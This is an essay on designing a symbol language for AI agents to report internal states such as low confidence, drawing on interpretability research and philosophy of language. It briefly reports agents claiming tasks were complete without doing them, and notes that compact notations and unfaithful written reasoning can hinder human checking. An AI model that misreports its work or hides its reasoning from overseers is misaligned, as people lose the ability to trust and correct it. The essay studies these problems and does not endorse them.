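# Could a Designed Symbolic Language Let AI Agents Express Their Own States to Each Other?

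## What the proposal is, and what an agent's own state could be

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as searching, running code, calling other software and handing on results. Developers often chain agents so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The agents mostly exchange ordinary text, along with commands and filled-in data fields. A state language would add a designed set of symbols, with rules for combining them, to represent conditions inside the agent that emits them. These could include low confidence in an answer, suspicion that the current task is a test, and internal patterns that resemble an emotion. An agent's "own state" here means a condition inside it that affects what it does and that nobody can simply read from the visible conversation.

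The simplest case has one symbol. Suppose agent A looks things up and agent B writes a report from what A finds. Somebody asks when a bridge opened. A has low confidence in its answer, 1932, so it adds an invented word and returns "1932 ZUV". When B reads ZUV, it searches for the date again before using it. Without ZUV, B would have copied the date into the report.

Two existing systems come close to this. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, gave small language models two new symbols, meaning "confident" and "unconfident". They ran each model on training questions, attached the "confident" symbol to its right answers and the "unconfident" symbol to its wrong ones, and trained the model on the result. The receiver was only a rule that sent a question to a larger model if the "confident" symbol's share of the probability fell below a threshold.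 With an 8-billion-parameter sender, passing on 39% of the questions in a standard exam-style benchmark was enough to match the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model working alone.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a real second agent that receives the report. The first agent sends its answer with a probability that the answer is right, which is a numerical version of ZUV. The second agent, which was trained on such reports, runs more searches when the probability is low.

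### Four links, and how each one breaks

For ZUV to do its job, four things have to hold:

1. A is in the state: its confidence really is low.
2. The state causes the symbol: A emits ZUV because its confidence is low, and would not have done so otherwise.
3. B takes ZUV to mean that A's confidence is low.
4. B's behaviour changes accordingly: it checks the answer.

Any of these can fail while the exchange still looks like two agents discussing a doubtful date.

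First, there may be no low confidence to report. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) measured entropy, or how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words, which ought to rise when a model is uncertain. Across five datasets, small models showed the same near-zero entropy on right and wrong answers. If A were such a model, it could still write ZUV in plausible places, even though by this measure it had no low confidence to report. Another measure might detect some, since entropy is calculated only from the model's output.

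Being unsure is also different from being wrong. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed two small models food photographs and degraded the pictures step by step. In the darkest pictures, one model's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, while the average probability it assigned to its answers fell by only 0.057. An agent like that would be honest in not emitting ZUV, but B would still get a wrong answer.

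The same experiment gives an example of a state that a symbol fails to express. Ferdous also had the model write down its confidence as a number, and the average stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, even though the model was nearly always right in some and wrong more than three times out of four on the darkest pictures. Its internal probabilities did mostly separate right answers from wrong ones, but the evidence for this is limited because each condition had about 100 pictures, so at 99% accuracy there was only one wrong answer to detect. The shortage of wrong answers doesn't affect the finding that written confidence barely changed, although Ferdous allows that the prompt may have caused part of that result.

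The opposite failure is harder to spot because the symbol is correct, though for the wrong reason. A might have learned in training to put ZUV after questions about obscure dates. It would then be right fairly often, even though its confidence had no effect on the symbol. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model (transformers are the standard design) only because training taught it the phrase. The same doubt applies to the symbols that Chuang and colleagues trained, because their labels recorded only whether an answer was wrong, not what was happening inside the model when it produced the answer. The model also marked a correct answer about the English Reformation "unconfident" and a wrong one about processor clock cycles "confident".

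B may also misread the word. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that a small set of signals can be precise for the sender and still mislead a receiver that has not calibrated to that version of the language. Say A emits ZUV when its confidence drops below 50%, but B learned the word from an agent that emitted it below 90%. B will treat a serious warning as a mild one. Matching labels are also poor evidence of matching states. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), two agents learned to label the same stimuli with one of nine symbols. Their agreement rose from 0.01 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their inner representations of the stimuli grew no more alike. This is encouraging in one way, since B apparently needn't resemble A inside to share a vocabulary with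 it.

Finally, B might define ZUV perfectly when asked and still copy the date. Fan and colleagues tested for this by altering the message. In their search task, where the second agent builds on the first agent's answer, accuracy was 59% with the real confidence number, 50% when they hid it and 49% when they replaced it with a random one, so the second agent was using the number. When the second agent only had to review a finished answer to a logic question, hiding the number barely changed accuracy (from 76.6% to 76.3%), probably because the reviewer could judge the reasoning directly. Random numbers lowered accuracy to 73.9%, so a bad signal can be worse than none. These tests show a good deal about how the receiving agent uses the number but much less about what the number expresses about the sender, because here too the training target was correctness.

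### What goes on inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model might receive ZUV as two tokens, or developers can add it to the vocabulary as a single token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (typically a few thousand) that it learned in training. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the top layer, a last step turns the final token's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

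Any state A is in while it answers must therefore show up in these numbers, though the model normally outputs only tokens, one at a time. "A's confidence is low" and "low confidence caused ZUV" both become claims about activations.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced such a path in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They showed the model a question with its own answer and had it rate its confidence in words such as "almost certain". The relevant information gathered at the line break just after the answer, around layers 21 to 25, and appeared at the last token of the prompt around layers 30 to 35. The final step converted it into a word. When the researchers replaced the activation at that line break in a high-confidence case with one from a low-confidence case, the reported confidence dropped, although the question and answer had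 not changed. So in this model, at least part of the report comes from an internal state that forms before the report.

Researchers have several tools for working with activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off them. To build one for ZUV, you would record the activation *h* for many of A's answers, label each answer as low-confidence or not, and look for weights *w* and an offset *b* such that

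σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the low-confidence answers and near 0 for the rest. (The function σ just squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) It is a weighted sum and little more. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It doesn't show that the model uses it.

A steering vector is for writing instead of reading. It is a direction in activation space that, when added to the activations, pushes the model towards a concept or condition. The usual recipe is a subtraction:

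*v* = (average activation in high-confidence cases) − (average activation in low-confidence cases)

and then, while the model runs, one replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with 25 cases of each kind. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the vector would pick up confidence and not accuracy. They then gave Gemma 3 27B 500 multiple-choice questions with the option of declining to answer. With the strongest push towards low confidence the model declined 66.5% of the time, and with the strongest push the other way, 7.0%. No probe could have delivered that, because a probe changes nothing.

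Both tools need somebody to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

with nearly all the *f*s at zero for any given token. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. People name a feature afterwards, by looking at the texts on which it is active, so the names are informed guesses. A feature that lights up on hesitant writing may stand for hesitation, or for question marks.

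### Three meanings of "own state"

Talk about what an agent "is feeling" or "has in mind" runs together a represented concept, a functional condition and a felt experience.

A represented concept is something the model has an internal pattern for. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them. The resulting vectors work as probes that respond to an emotion regardless of who has it. One test prompt for the "desperate" vector came from a user with an eviction notice and no savings, and the desperation in it is the user's. The researchers say that the vectors do not, by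 themselves, track the emotional state of any particular party, including the AI assistant. If ZUV is attached to the general concept of uncertainty, A may therefore emit it just because it is summarising a novel about an indecisive detective.

A functional condition affects the agent's own behaviour. Confidence is the clearest case. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured the confidence of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 1,000 questions, and later asked it the same questions with the option to decline. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than question difficulty did, and the model was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%. Emotion vectors can also affect behaviour. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "blissful" vector to the words describing an activity, the model's preference for that activity rose by an average of 212 points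 on a rating scale borrowed from chess, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. A represented concept counts as an agent's own state only to the extent that it affects what the agent does in this way.

Whether being unsure feels like anything to A is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and state that these do not imply any subjective experience. All four links could hold in a system that feels nothing. Probes, steering and behavioural tests provide evidence about represented concepts and functional conditions, but even perfect scores on all of them would not help settle whether the system feels anything.

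### Words, data formats and codes that nobody designed

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) defines a language as a vocabulary plus rules for building messages and rules for mapping each message to a meaning. By that definition, ZUV alone is hardly a language. It would start to become one if we added a rule that the next word names the doubtful part. "ZUV year" would then mean that the year is in doubt, and "ZUV bridge" would mean that A may have looked up the wrong bridge.

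Ordinary words can follow the same rule as ZUV. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) describes teaching a model, with about fifty examples, to add a hedging phrase whenever its probability for the right answer fell below a threshold. But people use a phrase like "I think" in many ways, often just to be polite, and the model has learned those uses too, whereas ZUV starts with only the use its designers give it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, favour invented words partly because a familiar label can lead people to assume that the machine's concept matches theirs. An invented word can still be used in an ordinary sentence.

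A data format only sets a message's layout. The agents in *GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering work, share a "Common Internal Language" that the software stores as JSON, a common text format made of named fields. The language's meaning comes from the field definitions and the rules that check them. B can't interpret a "confidence" field containing 0.4 until somebody specifies where the number comes from. Formats can also omit doubt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent torn between two searches may send the same search command as an agent sure of its choice. They propose attaching information from the sender's internal activations to the message. That could convey far more than ZUV does, including where the doubt comes from, but a person reading the log would understand little of it.

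Agents can also develop a code by themselves. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents from scratch with seven meaningless tokens. Each agent could see only its own state but needed to know its partner's to do the task. The tokens came to carry mainly the sender's own state, although nobody had told the agents to use them that way. Wu and Xiao set aside the question of felt experience. Researchers have to work out afterwards what such a token means, by measuring and intervening, whereas the meaning of ZUV is written down before A ever emits it, so they can catch A using it wrongly.

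## Deciding whether a new language is needed at all

In the bridge example, A could have returned "1932, but I'm not confident about this", and B could still have searched again. Anyone who proposes ZUV has to show that it does something this sentence doesn't. Most of the published arguments concern slightly different proposals, such as words for people to use with machines, so we need to check carefully which ones apply to agents reporting their own states.

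### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines understand the world through different concepts. One of their examples is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised strong players, and AlphaGo won. The move may have reflected a general pattern that people have no name for. Chess offers firmer evidence, because researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So at least some machine concepts are both new to people and learnable. If the same is true of conditions inside a model, "unsure" may be a poor label for whatever happens in A when it doubts a date. This is far from certain, because the chess concepts describe patterns on the board rather than conditions inside the player.

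They also explain why a word might be better than a full description. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never be needed again, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys no information. Useful words lie between these extremes. For A, one extreme would be the full activation, thousands of numbers that will never recur exactly, and the other would be "something is off". ZUV is specific enough for B to act on and general enough to reuse.

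But this argument is about differences between people and machines. If A and B are copies of the same model, they presumably have the same concepts, so the mismatch that Hewitt and colleagues describe would arise only for the person reading the log.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, deal with agents directly. They treat writing a message as a function *f* that turns the sender's internal state *h* into a sentence. Many different states produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't run *f* backwards and has to settle for an estimate, *ĥ*. They add up the expected squared error over all the turns of an exchange:

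*L* = Σₜ E‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²

The argument is that *L* can't reach zero in ordinary language, and that errors build up because each agent acts on its own reading of the last message. Suppose agent A has found two bridges with the same name and doesn't know which one the user means. It writes "I'm not sure about 1932", which it would also write if it had the right bridge but the date was smudged. Agent B checks the date, finds 1932 confirmed, and reports it, but the user meant the other bridge.

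The example is realistic, but the mathematics isn't a reason to use ZUV. Any finite set of symbols lumps many states together, and ZUV lumps together more of them than English does. Zhou and colleagues therefore want agents to exchange arrays of numbers, not new words. Their *L* also increases with every lost detail, even though B needs to know only one or two things about A. Zhou and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. In one of the studies they rely on, agents reported tasks as complete without having done them, and an agent could misuse an invented symbol for "done" in the same way.

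The remaining, narrower point is that English leaves open which state a phrase stands for, and that designers can settle this in advance. Earlier designers of agent languages did so. Zhou and colleagues mention two such languages, KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and ACL (the Agent Communication Language), which specify for each type of message what must be true before an agent sends it and what effect it should have.

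English words for feelings raise another problem. A language model is trained on many people's descriptions of their own anxiety, so it learns where a person would write "I'm anxious" and can write it there whether or not it has a corresponding internal state. The reader then assumes the rest of what anxiety involves, including dread and the wish to get away. Hewitt and colleagues' worry about familiar labels applies here too. They would rename even the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI researchers found to track whether a text was positive or negative.

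A model can't copy how people use a word that appears in no existing text. A developer loses this advantage by defining the word in the instructions. If the developer tells the model that ZUV means "I feel unsure", the model can write ZUV wherever it would have written that phrase. To keep the advantage, the developer has to train the model to use the word when certain conditions are measured inside it.

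### The case against

Sowa (1984), in *Limits of Conceptualization*, argued that English can express anything an artificial language can, just as precisely. The equation 2+2=4 abbreviates an English sentence. People define more obscure notations using simpler ones, and the simplest using ordinary words. On this view, a developer can write "in these messages, 'unsure' means that your confidence is below 50%" instead of using ZUV.

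Hewitt and colleagues grant that a description in existing words may always be possible, but they think it would often be too long to use, as it would be if we had to talk about houses without the word "house". That is a good argument for short terms, but English adopts new short terms all the time. Sowa counts chemical formulas and doctors' prescriptions as part of the natural language that experts use with each other, and by that standard "1932 ZUV" is English with a bit of jargon in it. The remaining choice is between a new word and an old word with a new definition, and the new definition may not override the uses the model has already learned. One could easily test this by giving "unsure" and ZUV the same definition and seeing which one A uses more accurately.

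Sowa's other point is that artificial languages get their precision by covering less, so a formal language can't express what English can express only vaguely. This is harder to answer, because giving a vague condition a symbol won't make it clearer. The best reply is that a developer could attach a symbol to a pattern found by measurement, even if nobody can yet describe that pattern well. English could still describe the measurement, but the symbol would let B refer to the condition while people worked out what it was.

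All the doubts about the old self-reports also apply to a new symbol. The model that gave a confidence of about 0.9 whether it was nearly always right or mostly wrong would probably do no better with an invented scale. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what is in the model. They judge a new word by whether it helps people and machines communicate something useful. ZUV could pass that test if it made B's reports more accurate, even if A emitted it purely out of habit after obscure dates.

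The doubt remains, but using ZUV makes it much easier to investigate. The developers wrote or collected every example from which A learned ZUV, so they can search those examples for shortcuts like the one about obscure dates. Nobody can search every example from which A learned "I'm not sure".

### What happened when models invented their own notation

Another objection is that language models learned from human text and have no experience of a new language. The most relevant evidence comes from *When LLMs Develop Languages*, in which Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) had models invent compact notations for working through exam questions, to replace the long step-by-step English that models usually write.

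The researchers first showed a model worked examples from a benchmark and asked it to design a notation that used as few tokens as possible without harming its reasoning. Each notation was a page of text listing symbols, grammar and rules for use. The "agents" were separate runs of a model with different examples and random seeds, and by default they produced 100 initial notations. The researchers then tried each notation on fresh questions. They kept the shortest correct answers, gave them back to the model, and asked it to refine or merge the notations behind them. The best notations passed to the next generation unchanged. The final tests used the fifth generation.

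For each new question, the same model read one-line summaries of the available notations and chose how to use them. It used one notation for an easy question, but for a harder one it could generate answers in several notations and take a vote, or use the notations in sequence. In one example, about the acceleration of a 2-kilogram mass, it used a physics notation to write *a* = *F*/*m* and an algebra notation to calculate the result.

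The models were Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, all with frozen weights. The seven benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which test professional and scientific knowledge; GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, which test mathematics from grade school to competition level; ScienceQA; and HotpotQA, which requires linking several facts.

Pei and colleagues' headline result is three to six times fewer generated tokens at about the same accuracy, but the token counts in their detailed results fell by a more modest factor of 1.6 to 5. The reduction was threefold or better in 12 of the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B went from 1,085 tokens per question to 228, and its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 47.7%. On the competition problems, it went from 4,234 tokens to 2,361, and its accuracy fell from 46.1% to 43.7%. These counts leave out the pages describing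 the notations, each 500 to 2,000 tokens long, which the model also has to read. A server can store and reuse these pages, which reduces the extra computation. With an allowance for this, Qwen3-8B used the equivalent of 283 tokens on MATH-500, against 890 for ordinary English.

So models can work in a notation they never saw in training, given only a description of it. But the successful notations relied heavily on algebra and recognisable abbreviations, which offer more clues than an arbitrary string like ZUV would. Pei and colleagues don't claim that the models invented anything independently of human language.

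The notations also transferred imperfectly between models. Qwen3-8B scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with its own notations and 81.8% with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.6 points when it used Qwen3-8B's. Llama3.1-70B, a much larger model from a different family, cut its tokens by about two thirds with Qwen3-8B's notations, and its accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of its score in English. Changing the receiving model therefore calls for testing the symbols again, but may not require developing new ones.

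None of this shows models expressing their own states. The symbols stand for things like "define", "cosine" and "final answer", and the selection process rewarded short, correct answers. Pei and colleagues' own theory brings out the difference. They prove a lower limit on the expected number of tokens, E[*N*], that a model needs to reach a given accuracy:

E[*N*] ≥ *I* / κ

Here *I* is the number of bits of information about the right answer that the text must supply, and κ is the most that any one token can supply. The formula doesn't measure information about the sender's condition, which the tokens of a state language would need to carry. B can learn a lot from "1932" about when the bridge opened without learning whether A has doubts. The nearest thing to a state symbol is a rule in some of the notations to stop once "conf" reaches a threshold such as 0.6, but Pei and colleagues don't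 test whether the "conf" value reflects anything inside the model.

One example from Pei and colleagues shows how loosely the symbols can relate to the model's actual reasoning. The model was asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them refuse to sit next to each other. Its compact working multiplies 7!, 4! and 5, which makes 604,800, but it then gives the correct answer, 1,440. The selection process would reward this working because it is short and ends in the right number. They do warn that such working is not guaranteed to be a faithful explanation of what the model did.

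They also accept that compact notation could make it harder for people to check what a system is doing, as some models' ordinary reasoning already does. They suggest requiring a readable explanation at the end, but the seating example makes such explanations hard to trust. A small state language has a better remedy, because software can replace each symbol in the log with its published definition. If the agents' usage drifts from those definitions, however, the translated log will still read smoothly but will be wrong, which may be worse than a log nobody can read.

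### Láadan and Lojban

People have tried building languages for inner states before. The science fiction writer and linguist Suzette Haden Elgin created Láadan to express women's perceptions better than existing languages did. In *The Construction of Láadan* (1988), she traces the idea to the autumn of 1981, when her reading included research on how languages come to have words for particular units of meaning. Her novel *Native Tongue* is about women building such a language, and she treated its reception as a ten-year experiment. The encyclopedia article *Native Tongue (Elgin novel)* reports her saying that she expected women either to take up Láadan or to reject it and build a better one. Neither happened, despite a published grammar and dictionary and a cassette tape. Literary Hub's *This Science Fiction Novelist Created a Feminist Language from Scratch* quotes her as saying in 2007 that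 no women's magazine had ever asked her about it.

Láadan's failure to catch on doesn't show that it expressed women's perceptions badly. In *Láadan, the Constructed Language in "Native Tongue" Books*, Elgin (1999) explained that uptake was only the fourth of her hypotheses, and that its failure left her knowing little about the other three, because nobody could test them until people used the language. She also wondered whether twenty years would have made a difference, and noted that Klingon, from *Star Trek*, was thriving. Similarly, if B ignores ZUV in a trial of a state language, the developer still doesn't know whether ZUV expresses A's state.

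Developers can train agents to use a language, so unlike Elgin's readers, agents don't need persuading. But other companies' developers would still have to adopt the symbols, and auditors would have to learn them. Gordin remarks in a preface to Rafey's *This is an Essay* (2015), which is about Láadan, that almost nobody knows any constructed language, so anyone writing about one has to teach it to the reader first.

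Lojban, another constructed language, has a large set of words for attitudes because its designers wanted people to be able to write everything they could say, including tone of voice. *Pure emotion indicators* gives the example of a speaker who has found a lost hat and can add *.ui* to express happiness, *.ua* to stress the discovery or *.uo* to mark that the search is over. The designers had only 39 short words of the right form available. According to The Lojban Reference Grammar's *Oooh! Arrgh! Ugh! Yecch! Attitudinal and Emotional Indicators*, they began with a long list of English emotion words and grouped them by what they had in common. New symbols for AI agents' states could carry over human assumptions in the same way, because a designer who starts from "anxious", "calm" and "desperate" has already decided which states to look for.

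Lojban speakers can add modifiers to these words, for example to show that they feel able to do something only with help. Lojban's *Attitudinal modifiers* predicts that most combinations will never be used and that a few will become stock phrases. Although this is the designers' forecast rather than a count of actual use, it is a reason to find out which combinations agents need before writing rules for all of them.

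In the Lojban grammar that Cowan sets out in *The Complete Lojban Language*, an attitude word makes no claim and so can't be true or false. Copying this feature would be a mistake, because B needs ZUV to make a claim that can be false, such as "my confidence is below 50%".

### Choosing between English, labels and a language

None of the projects described so far is a full state language, with symbols tied to measured conditions inside an agent, rules for combining them and a second agent that understands them. Other projects may well come closer. Some of those described have parts of one. Chuang and colleagues trained two symbols for confidence, and Fan and colleagues trained a second agent to act on a number. In *SLAi*, Ellis presents a "Symbolic Language for Artificial Intelligence Systems", but it is a set of pictures that people can use to discuss the components of an AI system, such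 as its inputs and its training. In a small study at one university, participants drew the same concepts in very different ways, and 88% rejected the proposed picture for an "actor". Designers evidently can't assume that a symbol's meaning will be obvious to others.

English is the sensible starting point, since it needs no setup and anyone can read the log. The next step is a fixed list of labels, which don't have to be invented words. LOW_CONFIDENCE will do if the developer defines it and checks how A uses it. A language with rules for combining symbols becomes worthwhile when the list gets too long. If A has to report any of five conditions, at any of three strengths, about any of ten parts of an answer, it needs either 150 labels or 18 symbols and a rule for their order.

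- Use plain English if people need to follow the exchange as it happens, if the states are rare or hard to predict, or if B already responds correctly to a sentence such as "I'm not sure which bridge this is".
- Use a fixed list of labels if a handful of states covers nearly everything B needs to know and B should respond to each one in a set way. Choose invented labels over English ones if A keeps using the English words out of politeness or habit, and train them on measured states, because a definition alone may bring the habit back.
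- Build a new language only if a list of labels has already proved useful and agents really do need many combinations. You should also be able to train and retest both sender and receiver, keep a public dictionary, and check regularly that the agents still use the symbols as it defines them.

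## Stating what would make a symbol mean a state

Suppose a developer writes the first entry in the language's public dictionary: "ZUV: the agent is unsure of the answer just given." A person can understand this entry, but it only ties ZUV to other words. A's doubt, if A has any, is a pattern of numbers, so something besides the definition has to connect ZUV to that pattern.

### Harnad's dictionary

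Harnad described this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), writing about older AI programs that manipulated symbols according to their shapes. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, so every entry leads only to more characters. A person who already has a language and knows the world might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would never learn what any of the characters mean. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, instead of only to the people who read its output.

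Harnad's own solution starts from perception. The shapes that horses cast on the retina let us judge how alike two horses look, but they blend into the shapes of mules and donkeys. To name a horse, we also need a detector, usually learned, that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. The word "horse" attaches to the detector's output. We can then combine such words to define others, so someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description.

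An agent's own states should in one respect be easier to ground than the things it talks about. A text-only model has had no direct contact with horses or bridges, but its confidence is already in its activations. The detector would have to distinguish low confidence from related things, such as a difficult question or a hesitant character in a novel. A linear probe is a detector of this kind. But if the probe runs on a researcher's computer and has no connection to when A writes ZUV, it grounds the researcher's use of the word, not A's.

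English words for doubt start with weaker grounding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with the language model GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through sensing and moving, from indirect grounding, through words. A learned "unsure" from text, so the word has at best indirect grounding until training ties it to A's own state.

### When a model's internals refer to anything

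*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies Harnad's question to language models, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols. Using numbers doesn't solve the problem by itself, since numbers derived from text may relate only to other numbers derived from text. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment from Bender and Koller. An octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and starts replying convincingly in place of one of them. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it is hard to see how its word "coconut" could refer to coconuts.

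Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things people call "grounding." A word can be linked to sensory images, to other words, to entries in a database, or to a shared understanding between speakers. These links all connect one representation to another, and only what they call referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. This matters for a state language because A and B could agree completely on how to use ZUV, and so have a shared understanding, without anything connecting the word to A's confidence.

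In some theories of representation, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carried that information. The second condition makes error possible. Natural selection kept some cells in the visual cortex because they detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is in error. Smoke can't be in error about fire, because it wasn't selected to indicate fire.

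Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text can meet both conditions. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but they can still refer to it because a chain of testimony connects their words to people who have. On their account, a language model adds a link to that chain. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning in which human raters reward truthful answers, so what survives training depends partly on the facts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, keeps both conditions.

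Chuang and colleagues trained their "unconfident" symbol on wrong answers, so under the second condition it means roughly "this answer is probably wrong", which is a claim about the answer rather than about the model's confidence. For ZUV to mean that A's confidence is low, the training would have to reward A for emitting it when its confidence is low, even when the answer turns out to be right.

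Some critics doubt that fine-tuning connects a model to the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. This would be a serious problem for self-reports, because if raters reward "I'm not sure" wherever a sensibly modest person would say it, the phrase will come to reflect the raters' opinion of when doubt is appropriate.

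Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, goes further. He holds that living organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them, and argues that a language model only borrows its raters' connection to that world. He concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from enough skill with words. One can accept this conclusion without accepting his view of organisms, and it is a good reason not to test ZUV by asking A what ZUV means.

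*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes another account, which doesn't rely on training history. On this account, what a part of an AI system represents depends on what people design, deploy or use the system to do, and on how the part contributes to that. The designers needn't know the part exists. For example, Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive seawater. The minerals that made their concrete so durable had the function of forming tough microscopic plates, even though the builders knew nothing about them. Similarly, if people deploy A to report its confidence, the component that carries information about confidence represents confidence, and it malfunctions when it carries the wrong information.

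This suits a designed language, since its designers have a purpose for every symbol. It also has the odd result that two identical models could mean different things by ZUV because their owners deployed them for different jobs. A developer doesn't have to settle the dispute if the dictionary, the deployment and the training all concern the same condition, because both accounts then give ZUV the same meaning.

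It would be safer for the dictionary to define ZUV by a measurement and add the English phrase "low confidence" as a comment. In a later summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's representations may not line up with human concepts, because its training rewards different things from those that shaped ours. The phrase might then be only a rough label for the state ZUV refers to.

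### A diary, a beetle and a box that opens

Measurement matters for a second reason, which comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation, one that has no outward sign and that nobody else can know about. The man defines S by concentrating on the sensation as he writes the letter. When he writes S again a week later, he has only his impression that the sensation is the same, and that impression is what we wanted to check. Checking it against another such memory wouldn't help. Wittgenstein elsewhere compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. He concludes that because there is no difference between using S correctly and seeming to, we can't speak of correct use here, and so the man has not given S a meaning.

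Wittgenstein makes a related point about shared words with his beetle in the box. He imagines that everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might hold different things, or something that keeps changing, or nothing. If "beetle" still has a use in these people's language, that use can't depend on what is in the boxes. Wittgenstein is attacking the idea that each of us gives "pain" its meaning by privately labelling an inner object, but he isn't denying that people have pains.

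A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check has to end with somebody recognising something. If the diarist checks S against a gauge, he still has to recognise the number on the dial. This is true, but other people can read the dial too, and a second instrument can show that the first is faulty, whereas there is no comparable check on the diarist's impression.

With an AI agent, others can look inside the box. A's developer can record the activations behind each ZUV, compare them with those behind earlier ones, and alter them to see whether ZUV disappears. So Wittgenstein's argument doesn't rule out a symbol for a functional condition such as low confidence. It does count against some easy ways of making one. If a developer asks A to look inward and invent a word for whatever it finds, but keeps no record of activations, A is in the diarist's position, because nobody, including A, could show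 that it had used the word wrongly the next day.

B normally sees only text, so it has to rely on somebody else's checks of A's activations. When A belongs to another company, B's developer may not be able to inspect them either. A contract or an audit could remove that obstacle, whereas the diarist's sensation is private in principle. Even with access, a symbol defined as "what being unsure feels like to A" would still have the diarist's problem, because activations don't settle whether A feels anything.

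Looking inside A also doesn't tell us which state to look for. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke argued that any finite set of past uses fits many different rules. Suppose A has emitted ZUV 1,000 times, always with low confidence and always about a date. That record fits both "my confidence is low" and "my confidence in a date is low". The next time A has low confidence about a person's name, whether it emits ZUV will rule out one of these rules, but others will always fit. Whether A should emit ZUV for the name depends on the dictionary's definition, which we can't get by inspecting A.

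Wittgenstein considers giving S an outside check. Suppose the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes S. S now has a use, because he can report the rise without a gauge, but it no longer matters whether he has recognised the same sensation each time. The same problem arises if a developer checks ZUV only against wrong dates. ZUV may become an excellent warning of wrong dates whether or not it has anything to do with low confidence.

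### Sellars on how people could learn to report thoughts

If people can't name their inner states by private labelling, we need another account of how they came to talk about those states. Wilfrid Sellars gave one in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), which he presented as a fictional history.

He imagines a community whose language covers only public things, including what people do and say. A man called Jones notices that people often behave intelligently without speaking. To explain this, he theorizes that people have inner episodes, which he calls thoughts, that resemble silent speech and lead to what they do. At this stage "thought" is a theoretical term, like "atom" when nobody could observe one. Once Jones has taught others the theory, Tom can look at Dick's behaviour and say that Dick is thinking about lunch, and Dick can use the same evidence to say it of himself.

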